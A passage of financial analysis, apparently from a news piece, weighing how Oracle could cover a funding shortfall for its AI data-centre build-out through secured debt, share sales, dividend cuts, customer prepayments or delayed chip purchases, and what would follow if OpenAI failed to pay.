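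Secured debt could attract lenders who would not buy Oracle's unsecured bonds. Oracle had $100 billion of property, plant and equipment at the end of May 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Much of that must be chips and other hardware, and lenders would advance less against these than against land or buildings. Existing bondholders would lose most from secured borrowing, because secured lenders would have first claim on Oracle's newest equipment if it later defaulted.

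Selling shares would be the best choice for bondholders, but how much it would dilute shareholders depends on the share price. At $116, raising $15 billion would take about 129 million new shares, or roughly 4% of the company. At half that price, it would take 8%. A sale would also break the October promise, and investors who bought in November expecting no further sales would have reason to feel misled.

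Suspending the ordinary dividend would not break any financing promise and would save about $6.2 billion a year, or roughly 40% of the gap. 财联社 reported that Oracle told investors in October that its priorities were its investment-grade rating, its dividend and growth. If it lost the rating, it would have to choose between the other two. Dividends on the preferred shares cost only about $325 million a year, and Oracle generally cannot pay an ordinary dividend while any preferred dividends are overdue.

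Advance payments from customers are the most attractive source of money for everyone except the customers, who would have to pay before they received the capacity. OpenAI depends on investors for its own cash, but Oracle's other large customers include Meta and Nvidia, which could pay in advance far more easily. If Oracle gave priority to customers that paid early, Meta and Nvidia might get new capacity sooner and OpenAI later, as far as the contracts allowed.

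Postponing chip purchases would save Oracle the most cash while delaying the least construction. Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts of capacity by the end of fiscal 2028, and the chips for one gigawatt cost at least $50 billion. Postponing the chips for 0.3 gigawatts, about 4% of the planned addition, would therefore cover a $15 billion gap. Oracle would receive the revenue from that capacity later, and it would still owe rent on any finished building it left empty. Its annual report also says late components could lead to penalties.

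Oracle would probably combine several of these measures. It could manage a $15 billion shortfall with a smaller dividend, more money from customers and a few months' delay at one or two sites. OpenAI might then receive some of its computing power late, but most of it on schedule.

If OpenAI failed to pay, construction for it would slow sharply even if Oracle had kept its investment-grade rating. Dubitsky estimates that if Oracle's customers paid only a quarter of what they have promised, the programme would fall $514 billion short, more than Oracle could raise by selling bonds or shares. Oracle would then stop buying chips for a customer that could not use them, which would save a great deal of cash, and would look for new tenants while paying rent on the buildings.
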